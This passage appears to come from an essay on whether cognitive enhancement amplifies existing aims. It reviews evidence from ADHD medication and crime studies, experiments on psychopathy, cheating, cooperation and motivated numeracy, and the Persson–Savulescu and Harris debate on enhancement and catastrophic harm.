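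The rise in ADHD prescribing in Sweden gives some idea of what happens as treatment spreads. Li, Coghill and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Prescribing of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Medication and Real-World Outcomes Over Time*, studied 247,420 people there who took ADHD medication between 2006 and 2020. The share of the population taking it rose from an average of 0.4% in the first five years to 1.6% in the last five.

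Li and colleagues compared each person with himself or herself. For people with convictions, they checked whether these fell more often in the months with medication or in the gaps between prescriptions. This removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same, such as genes, upbringing and, if they are stable, values. It does not remove the effect of things that change. For example, a man who loses his home may stop collecting his pills and start stealing in the same month.

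In 2006–2010, people's conviction rate during medicated periods was 0.73 times their rate during unmedicated ones. As prescribing spread, this association weakened, and by 2016–2020 the ratio was 0.84. Over the same period, the share of women among patients rose from 34% to 42%, and the share of users aged 16 and over with any conviction fell from 22% to 13%. When the researchers matched later patients to the earlier ones by age and sex, the ratios for the three five-year periods were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.77, with no significant trend. The drugs may therefore still work as well as before for the kind of patient who took them in 2006, but less well for the newer kinds.

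Li and colleagues think newer patients have milder symptoms, and say there is little evidence about people who fall just short of a diagnosis. The best evidence on borderline patients comes from Norway, where some clinics medicate far more of their ADHD patients than others. Whether a child with mild symptoms gets the drug therefore depends partly on where the family lives, which is somewhat like a lottery. *Psychiatric diagnosis on the edge* (Vitiello, Mykletun and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who used these differences found that medication slightly reduced violent and public-order crime among males, but had no effect on other crime or on crime by females.

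This pattern fits the idea that the drugs restrain impulses, since fights and drunken disorder are rarely planned. There is also no sign that other crime rose, which we would expect if medication made patients much better at theft or fraud. But the category of other crime presumably includes both shoplifting and careful embezzlement, and few teenagers have the opportunity to embezzle.

Healthy people who take the drugs differ even more from the patients in the Swedish studies. Bowman and colleagues' volunteers tried harder on such drugs but did worse, so a fraudster with normal attention might get no better results from methylphenidate. If so, current drugs would neither reform him nor make him much better at fraud. A future drug that improved healthy people's planning could affect crime in ways that no study of methylphenidate would reveal.

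### Trials in prisons

Prisons should be a good place to test whether better attention makes offenders more or less dangerous, and researchers can assign medication at random there. In *Randomised controlled trial of the short-term effects of osmotic-release oral system methylphenidate*, Asherson, Johansson and colleagues (2023) gave methylphenidate or a placebo for eight weeks to 200 male prisoners aged 16 to 25 with ADHD. Three-quarters of the men met the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, a lasting pattern of disregard for other people's rights. The drug had no detectable effect on aggression, attitudes to violence or serious incidents in the prison records.

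The drug had no detectable effect on attention either, so the trial provides little evidence about how better attention affects prisoners' conduct. Symptoms improved by at least a fifth in 48% of the men in each group. The men in the drug group took only 47% of their doses, mostly because they did not turn up at the pharmacy.

The result is also a reason to be cautious about weaker designs. In an earlier pilot study without a placebo group, young offenders' symptoms had improved enormously on the drug. *The need for speed*, a review of ADHD treatment in prisons, says that the researchers suspected the pilot had overestimated the effect and attributed only about a fifth of the improvement to the medication.

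Carlander, Rydell and colleagues (2024), in *A Remedy for Crime*, searched for every study of ADHD medication that began while the patients were in prison. They found five papers on three groups of men, with 284 prisoners in all. Only one reported on reoffending. It followed up a Swedish trial in which the drug had greatly reduced symptoms. A year after the study, 3 of 11 released men said they had reoffended, and after three years 5 of 15 said so. The usual reoffending rate in Sweden is 70% to 80%.

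These men resemble people with bad aims more than most patients do. *Long-term functional outcome in adult prison inmates with ADHD receiving OROS-methylphenidate* reports that 22 of the 23 participants assessed for personality disorders had antisocial personality disorder. Encouragingly, few said they had gone back to crime, though the offences they admitted included fraud. But these are only 15 men's reports about themselves, and men who keep in touch with researchers for three years are probably doing better than those who don't.

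### People with callous traits

Many people with ADHD have ordinary values and act on them erratically. People who care little about others are a harder test, because better impulse control may just make them more efficient at using people. Psychologists call the extreme psychopathy, a combination of low empathy, manipulativeness and antisocial behaviour.

In *What makes a "successful" psychopath* (2021), Emily Lasko and David Chester used seven years of data on 1,354 American adolescents who had committed serious offences. Every six months, participants answered questions about their psychopathic traits, impulse control, suppression of aggression and any new crimes. Those who started out more grandiose and manipulative showed steeper rises in both impulse control and suppression of aggression. This link was stronger among those who did not reoffend. Ellwood (2021), in *Longitudinal study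 suggests greater impulse control separates ‘successful’ from ‘unsuccessful’ psychopaths*, reports that the link was nearly twice as large in this group for impulse control and more than twice as large for suppression of aggression.

Lasko and Chester take this to support a compensatory model, in which some psychopathic people develop enough restraint to keep their antisocial impulses in check. If they are right, self-control in a callous person can reduce harm. Kant's example of the cool scoundrel suggests the opposite, but the two ideas are compatible. A young man who robs people on impulse is likely to end up in prison, which he probably wants to avoid. More self-control may lead him to stop robbing people without making him care about them.

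"Successful" is also a low standard here. Young (2020), in *"Successful" psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses*, explains that the researchers counted anyone who did not reoffend as successful. They got similar results when they allowed a few offences, and when they used school enrolment instead. A man who stays in school and breaks no laws but cheats his friends would count as successful by either measure.

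The measures are also open to doubt because they rely on what the young people said about themselves, and the ones of most interest were the most manipulative. A teenager who learns to control himself may also learn to give the answers that researchers and probation officers want. The participants' self-control was also not raised experimentally. Some may have stopped offending because they found a job or moved away from their friends, and then described themselves as calmer. In a university announcement on ScienceBlog, Lasko said that the researchers do not know what causes the increase.

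Self-control can also rise steeply without reaching a high level. In a passage that Ellwood quotes, Lasko and Chester write that successful psychopathic people may gain self-control faster than their more prosocial peers but end up "ultimately falling short of them". Lasko and Chester's participants may therefore be more like ADHD patients who recover a lost ability than healthy people who take an enhancer. A callous person whose self-control is already excellent would be a better model of the fraudster.

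An earlier study looked for such people outside the justice system. Lasko, Chester and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density*, scanned the brains of 80 adults in steady relationships and 64 students to measure grey matter density in a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps people inhibit impulses. Students with more callous and manipulative traits had denser grey matter on the left side of this region. Among the couples, the link was not statistically significant. Even a firm result would not show how the students behaved, because the researchers counted them as successful simply for being at university.

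To find out whether self-control makes callous people worse, researchers need to measure the two traits separately and see how they combine. Pechorro, Curtis and colleagues (2022), in *Dark Triad Psychopathy Outperforms Self-Control in Predicting Antisocial Outcomes*, gave questionnaires to 567 Portuguese pupils aged 14 to 18. Psychopathic traits predicted delinquency much more strongly than low self-control did (coefficients of 0.54 and 0.16), and the same was true for aggression used to get what they wanted (0.52 and 0.15). Pupils who agreed with statements such as "I tend to be callous or insensitive" got into more trouble. So did pupils with less self-control, however callous they were, but the effect was smaller.

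That suggests what people care about matters more than how well they restrain themselves, at least for misconduct at school age. But the pupils answered all the questions at once, so the figures cannot show which trait caused what. The analysis also added up the traits' effects without testing whether self-control has a different effect in callous pupils, as the amplification claim predicts.

Suppose someone's misconduct is 5*k* − 2*r* + *dkr*, where *k* is how callous they are and *r* is how much self-control they have. One more unit of self-control then changes their misconduct by *dk* − 2. If *d* is zero, self-control reduces everyone's misconduct by the same amount. If *d* is 1, it reduces misconduct in people whose *k* is below 2 and increases it in people whose *k* is above 2. Pechorro and colleagues' models have no term like *dkr*, so they would give an average effect even if self-control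 helped most pupils and made a few more dangerous.

### Control in honest people and cheats

Experiments on cheating come closer to testing whether the same ability has different effects in different people. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, put 40 people in a brain scanner and showed them pairs of pictures. The researchers told participants that each pair contained three differences and paid them up to 40 cents whenever they said they had found all three, without requiring them to point out the differences. Half the pairs had only one or two differences, so anyone who claimed the money for those pairs was cheating, or at best mistaken. Participants thought the study was about visual search, and none guessed its real purpose.

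People cheated at 26% of their opportunities on average, but the rate varied widely, with some cheating only once or twice and a few cheating at all but one or two chances. They cheated on 36% of the pairs with two differences and 16% of the pairs with one, so they seem to have preferred small lies to big ones.

The researchers then looked at brain regions that are usually active when people hold back a response. More activity in one of these regions, the left inferior frontal gyrus, went with a lower chance of cheating on that pair in frequent cheats, but a higher chance in mostly honest people. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, the association reverses at about one standard deviation above the average rate of cheating, so the frequent cheats here are people who cheated at around half their opportunities or more.

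Speer and colleagues conclude that control helps people override their moral default, meaning whatever they usually do when they could cheat. If so, more control should make honest people and cheats behave more alike, because it moves each person away from their own habit. If control amplified existing tendencies instead, the two groups would move apart, with honest people becoming more reliably honest and cheats cheating more.

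A defender of the amplification claim could reply that everyone in the scanner had two aims, to make money and to think well of themselves. Speer and colleagues say something similar. An honest person occasionally wants the 40 cents, a cheat occasionally wants to feel decent, and both use control to pursue the aim they habitually neglect. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim much less useful for prediction, because knowing that someone is honest would no longer tell us what they would do with more control.

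The honest person who cheats also shows why cognitive control, the ability to hold back a habitual response, is not quite the same as self-control. If she values honesty but talks herself into lying for 40 cents, she has given in to temptation, which is a failure of self-control on the goal-based definition. Yet she may have used the same mental ability that helps the cheat tell the truth. A drug that strengthened this ability would not determine which responses people held back.

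The scans cannot show that control caused anyone's choice. A lifelong tea drinker who orders coffee might show similar activity because the order is unusual. In the commentary *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* (2020), Abe asked whether overriding a good habit is the same process in the brain as overriding a bad one. To find out, the original team of Speer, Smidts and Boksem went back to the same 40 people. In *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating* (2021), they trained a computer program on the detailed patterns of activity, and it told the two kinds of override apart 78% of the time. They suggest that the region may register whether a choice breaks a moral norm, or that cheats suppress a wish for money when they act honestly, while honest people suppress a wish to feel good about themselves when they cheat. If the processes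 differ, a drug might strengthen one more than the other.

Changing people's control and watching what they do is a better test than scanning them. Speer, Martinovici and colleagues (2023) did this in *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences*, using stress to weaken control. In their study, 120 students played the picture game, did a randomly assigned stressful or easy task, and then played again. In the stressful task, students held a hand in ice-cold water and counted backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17, while an unfriendly experimenter corrected them and a camera appeared to film them. In the easy task, they used lukewarm water and counted to 25.

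Stress made students who had cheated a lot cheat more, and it made very honest students slightly more honest. The published coefficients imply that stress roughly doubled the odds of cheating for someone who cheated one standard deviation more than average in the first round, and cut them by about a quarter for someone who cheated one standard deviation less. This pattern is almost invisible in the group averages. Stressed students went from cheating on 39% of opportunities to 43%, and the others from 44% to 43%. These figures exclude the most extreme students because they had little room to become more honest or more dishonest.

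This supports the override account, since people followed their usual tendencies more closely when they had less control. By the same logic, a drug that improved control might make cheats more honest and honest people a little less so. The inference is uncertain, because stress also makes immediate rewards more tempting, and improving an ability may not have the opposite effect of impairing it. The stakes were also only a few cents, and nobody visibly lost anything, so an honest person with a sharper mind might find it easier to pocket 40 cents from a research budget but still never consider robbing a friend.

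Other experiments have weakened control by keeping people's minds busy. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022), people could earn more by misreporting private die rolls while they tried to remember strings of letters. Longer strings reduced lying in two of three experiments, as one would expect if most participants were honest by habit and needed spare capacity to lie. Psychologists still disagree on whether honesty or dishonesty comes more naturally, and *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty* describes the evidence as conflicting. Differences between people, of the kind Speer and colleagues found, may explain some of the conflict.

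### Planned crimes and rare offenders

The best evidence concerns impulsive misconduct, but amplification is most worrying when misconduct is planned. Pechorro and colleagues note that researchers have connected Machiavellianism, a trait that combines cynicism with long-term scheming, mostly with white-collar and financial crime. Among the pupils they studied, it did not significantly predict ordinary delinquency, such as shoplifting, though it did predict slightly more serious crimes. Schoolchildren have little opportunity to commit investment fraud, and a scheming adult who commits it may go twenty years without a conviction. To find out whether better planning helps such people, researchers would need data on what they stole as well as on their convictions, for instance from audits of firms whose managers use the drugs.

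People who might cause mass harm are even harder to study, because there are so few of them. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill a huge number of people and has some chance of succeeding. There would be only about a 9% chance that the 89,672 people in Zhang and colleagues' crime analysis included even one such person. If the drug doubled that person's chance of success, the overall conviction rate would look the same.

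Even if none of the 89,672 people had committed misconduct, a good deal of risk would remain. When nobody in a group of *n* people does something, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, which here is about one in 30,000. In a country of ten million, a rate just under that limit would mean more than 300 people. Two years is also a short time to follow someone whose plan may take ten, and extra perseverance helps long plans most.

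## Evidence on intelligence, cooperation and biased reasoning

The Swedish studies concern drugs for attention and self-control. Researchers usually study how reasoning ability affects behavior by comparing people who already differ in it. If better reasoning improved people's aims, people who reason well would treat others well even when they didn't benefit from it. If it only served the aims they already had, they would treat others well only while they benefited.

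### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one player's earnings per round in the version that Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) used in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
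|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, yet two players who both defect earn 25 each, when they could have earned 48 each by cooperating. Repetition changes this incentive, because a partner can punish a defection in later rounds. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing again, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Everyone then moved on to a new partner.

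The participants, students at the University of Warwick, first took an intelligence test. Two days later, the researchers put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. Afterwards, the researchers asked roughly 100 participants how the groups had been formed, and only one or two mentioned intelligence.

For roughly the first 20 rounds, the two groups cooperated equally often. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% among the higher scorers and stayed at about 40% among the lower scorers.

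Much of the gap came from what players did just after both had cooperated. Defecting at that point gains 2 units but risks losing 23 in every later round. Lower scorers defected then somewhat more often, and these small differences built up as partners responded. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but fails to follow it. They also ran a stag hunt, a game in which nobody gains even briefly by breaking off cooperation, and the two groups cooperated equally. So the lower scorers' defections look more like lapses in planning than ill will.

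### A lower chance of meeting again

In another treatment, the chance of a further round was 50% instead of 75%. If intelligence made people generally more cooperative, the higher scorers should still have cooperated more. In all the lower-scoring sessions, cooperation fell from about 50% to very little. In three of the four higher-scoring sessions, it fell or stayed roughly flat. It rose in the fourth, which the researchers treat as an anomaly. The gap between the groups disappears only if that session is left out.

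A short calculation shows why the higher scorers might have changed their behaviour. Suppose some partners always defect, and the rest cooperate until someone defects against them and then defect for good. With a 75% chance of another round after each one, a game lasts four rounds on average. A player who meets one of the cooperators therefore earns an average of 4 × 48 = 192 units by cooperating and 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 by always defecting, a difference of 67. Against a constant defector, a player who opens with cooperation earns 13 units less, because the first round brings 12 units instead of 25. If *q* is the share of cooperators, cooperating earns more on average when 67*q* is more than 13(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 16%.

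With a 50% chance of another round, a match lasts two rounds on average. Cooperating with a cooperator then earns only 21 more than defecting (96 instead of 75), and *q* has to be above about 38% for cooperating to earn more overall. The researchers estimate that by the end of this treatment, about 40% of the higher scorers and 23% of the lower scorers were using conditionally cooperative strategies. The higher scorers were therefore close to the point where cooperating and defecting earn the same, which may be why one session moved towards cooperation while the others did not.

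This suggests that intelligence helped people see which choices earned more in the long run. Lowering the chance of another round made cooperation less profitable for the player, but defecting still cost a cooperating partner 36 units in that round. Someone moved mainly by concern for the partner would still have had nearly as much reason to cooperate. Proto and colleagues also asked participants whether they cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice, and the two groups gave similar answers.

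However, the treatment does not rule out a modest concern for others. Cooperating with a partner who is going to defect costs the player 13 units and gives the partner an extra 25. A player who was sure the partner would defect would cooperate only if they valued the partner's money more than half as much as their own, and many decent people would not value it that highly.

A comparison with personality supports the self-interest reading. The researchers formed other groups by agreeableness, a trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round of a match, but the gap mostly closed over the session. Intelligence had no effect at the start and a large one later. We would expect roughly this pattern if agreeableness reflects what people want and intelligence affects how well they learn to get it.

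Groups high in conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline and orderliness, cooperated less. Proto and colleagues attribute this to caution, since a cautious player avoids the risk of ending up with 12. Better discipline therefore may not bring the same gains as better reasoning, even when cooperation is in everyone's interest.

Some evidence points the other way. Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Burks and colleagues with a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, who can then send some back. People with higher test scores sent more. As second players, they returned more than others did to generous partners and less to stingy ones. Each pair played only once, so returning money brought no later reward. The second players' behavior looks like a sense of fairness, though it may also be a habit from ordinary life, where people usually meet again.

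In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, only the two players in each pair could gain or lose. Two fraudsters who could each betray the other to the police face much the same choice as the students, and a more intelligent pair might cooperate for longer and defraud more clients. Proto and colleagues suggest that if early childhood programmes raise intelligence, they could also increase cooperation in society, but whether that would be good for everyone depends on what people cooperate to do.

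### When players know each other's scores

When the researchers mixed higher and lower scorers without revealing anyone's score, the higher scorers did not exploit the lower scorers. Cooperation rose in both groups, and their earnings converged by the end. Lower scorers did better in mixed sessions than among themselves, perhaps because the higher scorers punished defections and so taught them that cooperation earned more.

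Anonymity may have helped players cooperate. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had 100 people in Germany play the same prisoner's dilemma. In half the sessions, each player saw their own test score and a narrow range containing their partner's. This cut the odds of a player cooperating in the first round of a match by about 70%. By the tenth match, the difference was around 15 percentage points.

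The change came mainly from whichever player had the higher score. Lower scorers did not significantly change how they played, but their odds of getting the worst payoff, 12, rose by 80%. Higher scorers did not earn significantly more as a result. In later matches they went back to cooperating about as often as players who had no information, apparently because they had learned that defecting did not increase their earnings.

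Two motives could explain the early defections. Higher scorers might have defected to take the 50, expecting a less able partner to cooperate naively, or to avoid the 12, expecting the partner to defect or make mistakes. The earlier paper does not establish which motive was at work. In the version published in 2024, Lambrecht and colleagues say that higher scorers trusted less able partners less, which fits self-protection better than greed.

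The same team also used a game in which two players earn something only if they agree on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. When the favoured player got 48 and the other 25, higher scorers who knew the scores pushed harder for the outcome they preferred. When the split was 48 and 12, they yielded more often, and the lower scorers earned more than they did without the information. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest this may be a kind of compensation, because people dislike inequality. But players may simply have used the scores to settle who got the larger share, which would not require kindness.

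In ordinary life, people usually have some idea of the abilities of those they deal with. If only some people took a reasoning drug, they might trust the others less, at least until they found out what they were losing by doing so. This is a guess, because the experiment did not make anyone more intelligent.

### Reading figures that one dislikes

Harris's hope that clear thinking will reduce racism assumes that people who are good with figures read them fairly. But such people may read figures unfairly when the answer matters to their political group, according to *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017).

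The researchers tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and readiness to reason with numbers. Each person then saw one table of invented results. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that 74.8% of the users improved, compared with 83.6% of the others, so people did better without the cream. Someone who looked only at the largest number, 223, could easily and wrongly conclude that the cream works.

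Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about gun control. The rows were cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up. The researchers swapped the column labels for half the participants on each topic, so the correct answer supported gun control in one version of this table and counted against it in the other.

Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, numerate people did much better than others, and politics made no difference. In the gun control version, participants were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among less numerate partisans and 45 among highly numerate ones.

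Kahan and colleagues explain this by what people have at stake. One voter's mistaken belief about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but voters who give up a view their friends share could lose those friends' trust. A numerate person who likes the answer the table seems to give at a glance can stop there, while one who dislikes it has a reason to do the sums and find out that it is wrong. This is close to the amplification claim, with loyalty to the group as the existing aim and numeracy as the capacity that serves it.

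Even in these results, numeracy did not make people less accurate. Suppose less numerate partisans are right 50% of the time when the answer suits them and 25% when it doesn't, while numerate partisans are right 70% and 25% of the time. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the two gaps. In this example, numerate people's answers divide more along political lines, but they are more accurate than less numerate people when the answer suits them and equally accurate when it doesn't.

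### Attempts to repeat the finding

The early follow-ups had mixed results. Connor and colleagues count four as successes, including one by Kahan and Peters themselves and one about climate change in Australia. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people read political data in a biased way, but did not find that numerate people were more biased. Connor and colleagues got the same result with 746 people, mostly British, and data about immigration policy. Their sample was less than half the size they had planned, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

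Persson, Andersson and colleagues published their predictions and planned analysis for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) before they collected the data, which made it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. (This Persson is not Savulescu's co-author.) *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) reports that the replication failed to find evidence for the pattern. Other researchers have classed the replication's results as mixed.

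Kahan and Peters argued that failed replications had relied on small samples of easily recruited people, and that the effect would appear only in a sample representative of ordinary Americans. To address this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) preregistered their study, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, and recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the whole US population. They first confirmed with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough. They kept the original numbers and the topic of gun control, and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

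Their test can be written as a formula for the chance of a correct answer:

*a* + *bm* + *cn* + *dmn*

Here *n* is numeracy, and *m* is 1 if the correct answer suits the person's politics and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *d* measures how much more numeracy helps when the answer is welcome. Similarly, the term *dkr* would have measured whether self-control works differently in callous people. For the original finding to hold, *d* must be clearly positive. Stagnaro and colleagues estimated it at 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Numeracy improved accuracy almost equally for unwelcome answers (0.110) and welcome ones (0.111).

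On gun control itself, the results leaned in the opposite direction from the original finding. Less numerate people were 19 percentage points more accurate when the answer suited them than when it did not, compared with 2 points for more numerate people, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Only the results on taxes resembled the original finding, and they were not significant either.

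Across all five topics, people were still about 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. Some of this gap could be reasonable, since someone who has read a lot about gun control may sensibly doubt one surprising table. But the gap remained about 8 points after the researchers accounted for people's existing beliefs about the policy's effects.

Later work in Britain also found biased reasoning, but no more of it among numerate people. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, showed each participant two invented studies of stricter rules on carbon dioxide emissions, one in which emissions fell and one in which they rose. In samples of 556 and 1,198 people, supporters and opponents of such rules tended to interpret the data in favour of their existing view, and numeracy did not affect how strongly they did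 so. More numerate people were better at noticing that the two studies had opposite results.

In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested whether making the arithmetic easier reduces bias. Participants judged invented data on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism, then judged the same data again with help. Instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. This suggests that people often rely on their politics because the arithmetic takes too much effort, and will accept an unwelcome answer if it is easy to see.

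Gustafsson and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that the finding of extra bias among numerate people has not been replicated, with one possible exception. That seems right, since the best test of the general claim found no effect, though one might still exist on some topics or in some countries. On present evidence, better reasoners are more accurate about political data whether or not they like the answer, and their mistakes are about as partisan as everyone else's.

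These results support Harris's view, but only about beliefs. None of the studies measured whether people who read the table correctly then changed their minds about gun control, let alone about what they wanted for its own sake.

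## The argument that cognitive enhancement alone raises the risk of catastrophe

Better reasoners are more accurate, but the numeracy studies don't suggest that they want better things. Persson and Savulescu worry about a similar gap on a larger scale, between what technology lets people do and what people want to do with it. For most of their history, humans lived in groups small enough for everybody to know each other. Their tools affected only their immediate surroundings, so one person could kill a neighbour but not the population of a continent. Persson and Savulescu think human moral psychology is adapted to that life.

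That changed in the middle of the twentieth century, when a few states built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to gain comparable power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism.

Harris reproduces their summary of the argument, which has five points:

1. Causing great harm is comparatively easy, much easier than producing an equally great benefit.
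2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or even individuals to harm millions of people.
3. A population as large as the Earth's is bound to include a few people immoral enough to want to do this, unless moral enhancement is extensive.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and is unlikely to be possible soon.
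5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and speeding it up by cognitive enhancement adds to the badness, until people find and apply effective moral enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu mention a drastic cut in population and mass genetic screening as other ways to get rid of the dangerous few, but they don't think anyone could do either effectively enough by morally acceptable means.

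The person who causes the catastrophe need not have taken a cognitive enhancer. An honest vaccine researcher may take one, discover a new technique and publish it, and a man who wants to kill millions may then read her paper. So the danger could grow even if enhancement made everyone who used it kinder, as long as some unenhanced people could still use the science it produced. This makes the argument harder to answer than the simple case of a person who uses enhancement to get better at fraud.

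### Whether harming is easier than benefiting

Harris spends most of his effort on the first point, the harm asymmetry. In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu supported it with the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which one man killed 32 people in a couple of minutes. They said it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in that time.

Harris calls this "manifestly absurd". Someone who notices a fire in a school and raises the alarm may save more than 32 lives in as many minutes. In December 2009, Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit, jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb and probably saved all 290 people on board.

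Persson and Savulescu reply that they never denied such rescues happen. They claim that people get fewer chances to save many lives than to kill many. Most drivers could kill several people on any working day by steering into a crowd, but very few will ever be in a position to save as many. Schuringa could save 290 lives only because someone else had already put them in danger.

This seems right about rescues, but people can also save lives by donating money. Persson and Savulescu accept that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most effective aid agencies. They call this a special circumstance because it depends on huge global inequality and on organisations that other people built. They say that, for a fair comparison, we should imagine a world with no laws or security measures against killing, where "harm agencies" killed people cheaply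 on a donor's behalf.

That comparison may be fair as a description of what people could do without institutions. It is less useful for predicting the effects of enhancement, since enhanced people would live in a world with aid agencies and police forces, and with no comparable agencies devoted to harm. Institutions have made it easier to help people and harder to harm them, so we can partly control how much easier harming is than helping. The obvious worry is a weapon that one person can make at home, which would bypass most of those institutions.

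Harris's best example is smallpox, which killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization eradicated it with a vaccination programme that began in 1967. A permanent preventive measure saves the people who would have died this year and in every later year. Harris adds that giving 32 children a polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes about as long as the Virginia Tech killings did, and that the vaccine and the semiautomatic handgun both took a long time to develop.

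Persson and Savulescu answer that the eradication programme took ten years and had to reach every country, including the worst governed. A deliberate release of the virus could start a global epidemic much faster and with less knowledge. English settlers spread smallpox among Aboriginal Australians and American Indians with infected blankets, long before anyone understood viruses. Even if protecting people from smallpox were as easy as infecting them, a killer could choose a different disease or a nuclear bomb. Defenders have to prepare for every weapon because he can pick whichever one they have no defence against.

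The result of the comparison depends partly on the length of time considered. If smallpox had gone on killing at its average twentieth-century rate, about four million people a year, eradication would have saved some 190 million lives by 2026, and the total would still be rising. Speed supports Persson and Savulescu's argument, but they give little weight to the enormous cumulative benefit of a good vaccine.

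### The house of cards

Persson and Savulescu have another argument for the asymmetry, which doesn't depend on how often opportunities arise. To stay alive, a person needs air, water, a working heart and many other things, and taking away any one of them kills her. They infer that killing her does more harm than saving her does good, even if the two are equally easy. The killer is responsible for the loss of her whole future, whereas the rescuer has supplied only one of the many conditions for it.

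The inference is doubtful on their own definition of a benefit. They say that to benefit someone is to make her better off than she would otherwise have been. Suppose a woman can expect 40 more good years. A poisoner who kills her takes those years away, and a doctor who saves her from certain death gives her the same 40 years, because without him she would have had none. The doctor may have to share the credit with others who helped keep her alive, such as her parents and the water company, but he makes as large a difference as the poisoner does.

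A weaker version of the argument survives this objection. If a machine has 100 essential parts, and each has a 99.9% chance of working on a given day, the machine works on about 90% of days. A mechanic has to maintain every part to keep it running, but a saboteur can stop it by removing just one. Complicated things are therefore easier to break than to maintain, although bodies and societies have some spare capacity, so a person can survive losing a kidney and a city can keep running after losing a power station.

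### Malice and incompetence

Harris responds to the third point by arguing that wicked people are not the only danger. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that someone "merely incompetent rather than malign" could cause a disaster. Harris also mentions the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He argues that moral enhancement would not have prevented a mistake, but cognitive enhancement might have.

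Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is dangerous and say they discussed negligence in 2008. They concentrated on malice to make the case for moral enhancement. Their third point implies only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient.

Accidents with biology have already happened. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, points out that an organism preserved in a laboratory has caused a worldwide pandemic.

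It is unclear whether cognitive enhancement would reduce such accidents overall, because it could make each person more careful but also increase the number of people who handle dangerous things. Suppose each person with the relevant skills has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, with 0.4 in a million from malice and 0.6 in a million from carelessness. A drug that halved the risk from carelessness would lower each person's total to 0.7 in a million. But if the drug also sped up science enough to double the number of people with those skills, the risk to everyone else would be 40% higher than without it.

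### Ultimate Harm and two senses of "worse"

Persson and Savulescu define Ultimate Harm as making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. A superpower could cause it by using its nuclear weapons to exterminate all sentient life. The harm would be colossal because life might otherwise have gone on for thousands of years. This assumes that life is usually better than non-existence, which they think most people believe.

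Persson and Savulescu argue that nobody can provide an "ultimate benefit" as great as the harm of ending all worthwhile life, because nobody can ensure that such life continues forever. Harris had argued that a good person can save the world as quickly as a madman with a doomsday machine can destroy it, by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu reply that this would not secure the future, since another madman may try tomorrow or an asteroid may strike.

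As with the poisoner and the doctor, this exaggerates the difference in size between the harm and the good. The rescuer preserves exactly what the madman would have destroyed, a future that still contains other madmen and asteroids. The important difference is that rescuers have to succeed against every attempt, because a single failure would destroy that future permanently.

The conclusion of the five-point argument is only that scientific progress is worse *in one respect*, so it could still be better overall. An ambulance, for example, is worse than a stretcher in one respect, because it can run somebody over. Almost anything that gives people more power is worse in one respect, so this conclusion would be hard to deny even if the harm asymmetry were false.

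Harris thinks the modesty is disingenuous. In the same 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu wrote that a very few malevolent people with this power would be enough to create an "unacceptable" increase in the risk of disaster, and that eliminating it would require morally enhancing everyone. He has a point, since calling a risk unacceptable sounds like a judgment that it outweighs the benefits. They answer that he ignores the passages where they explicitly left that question open.

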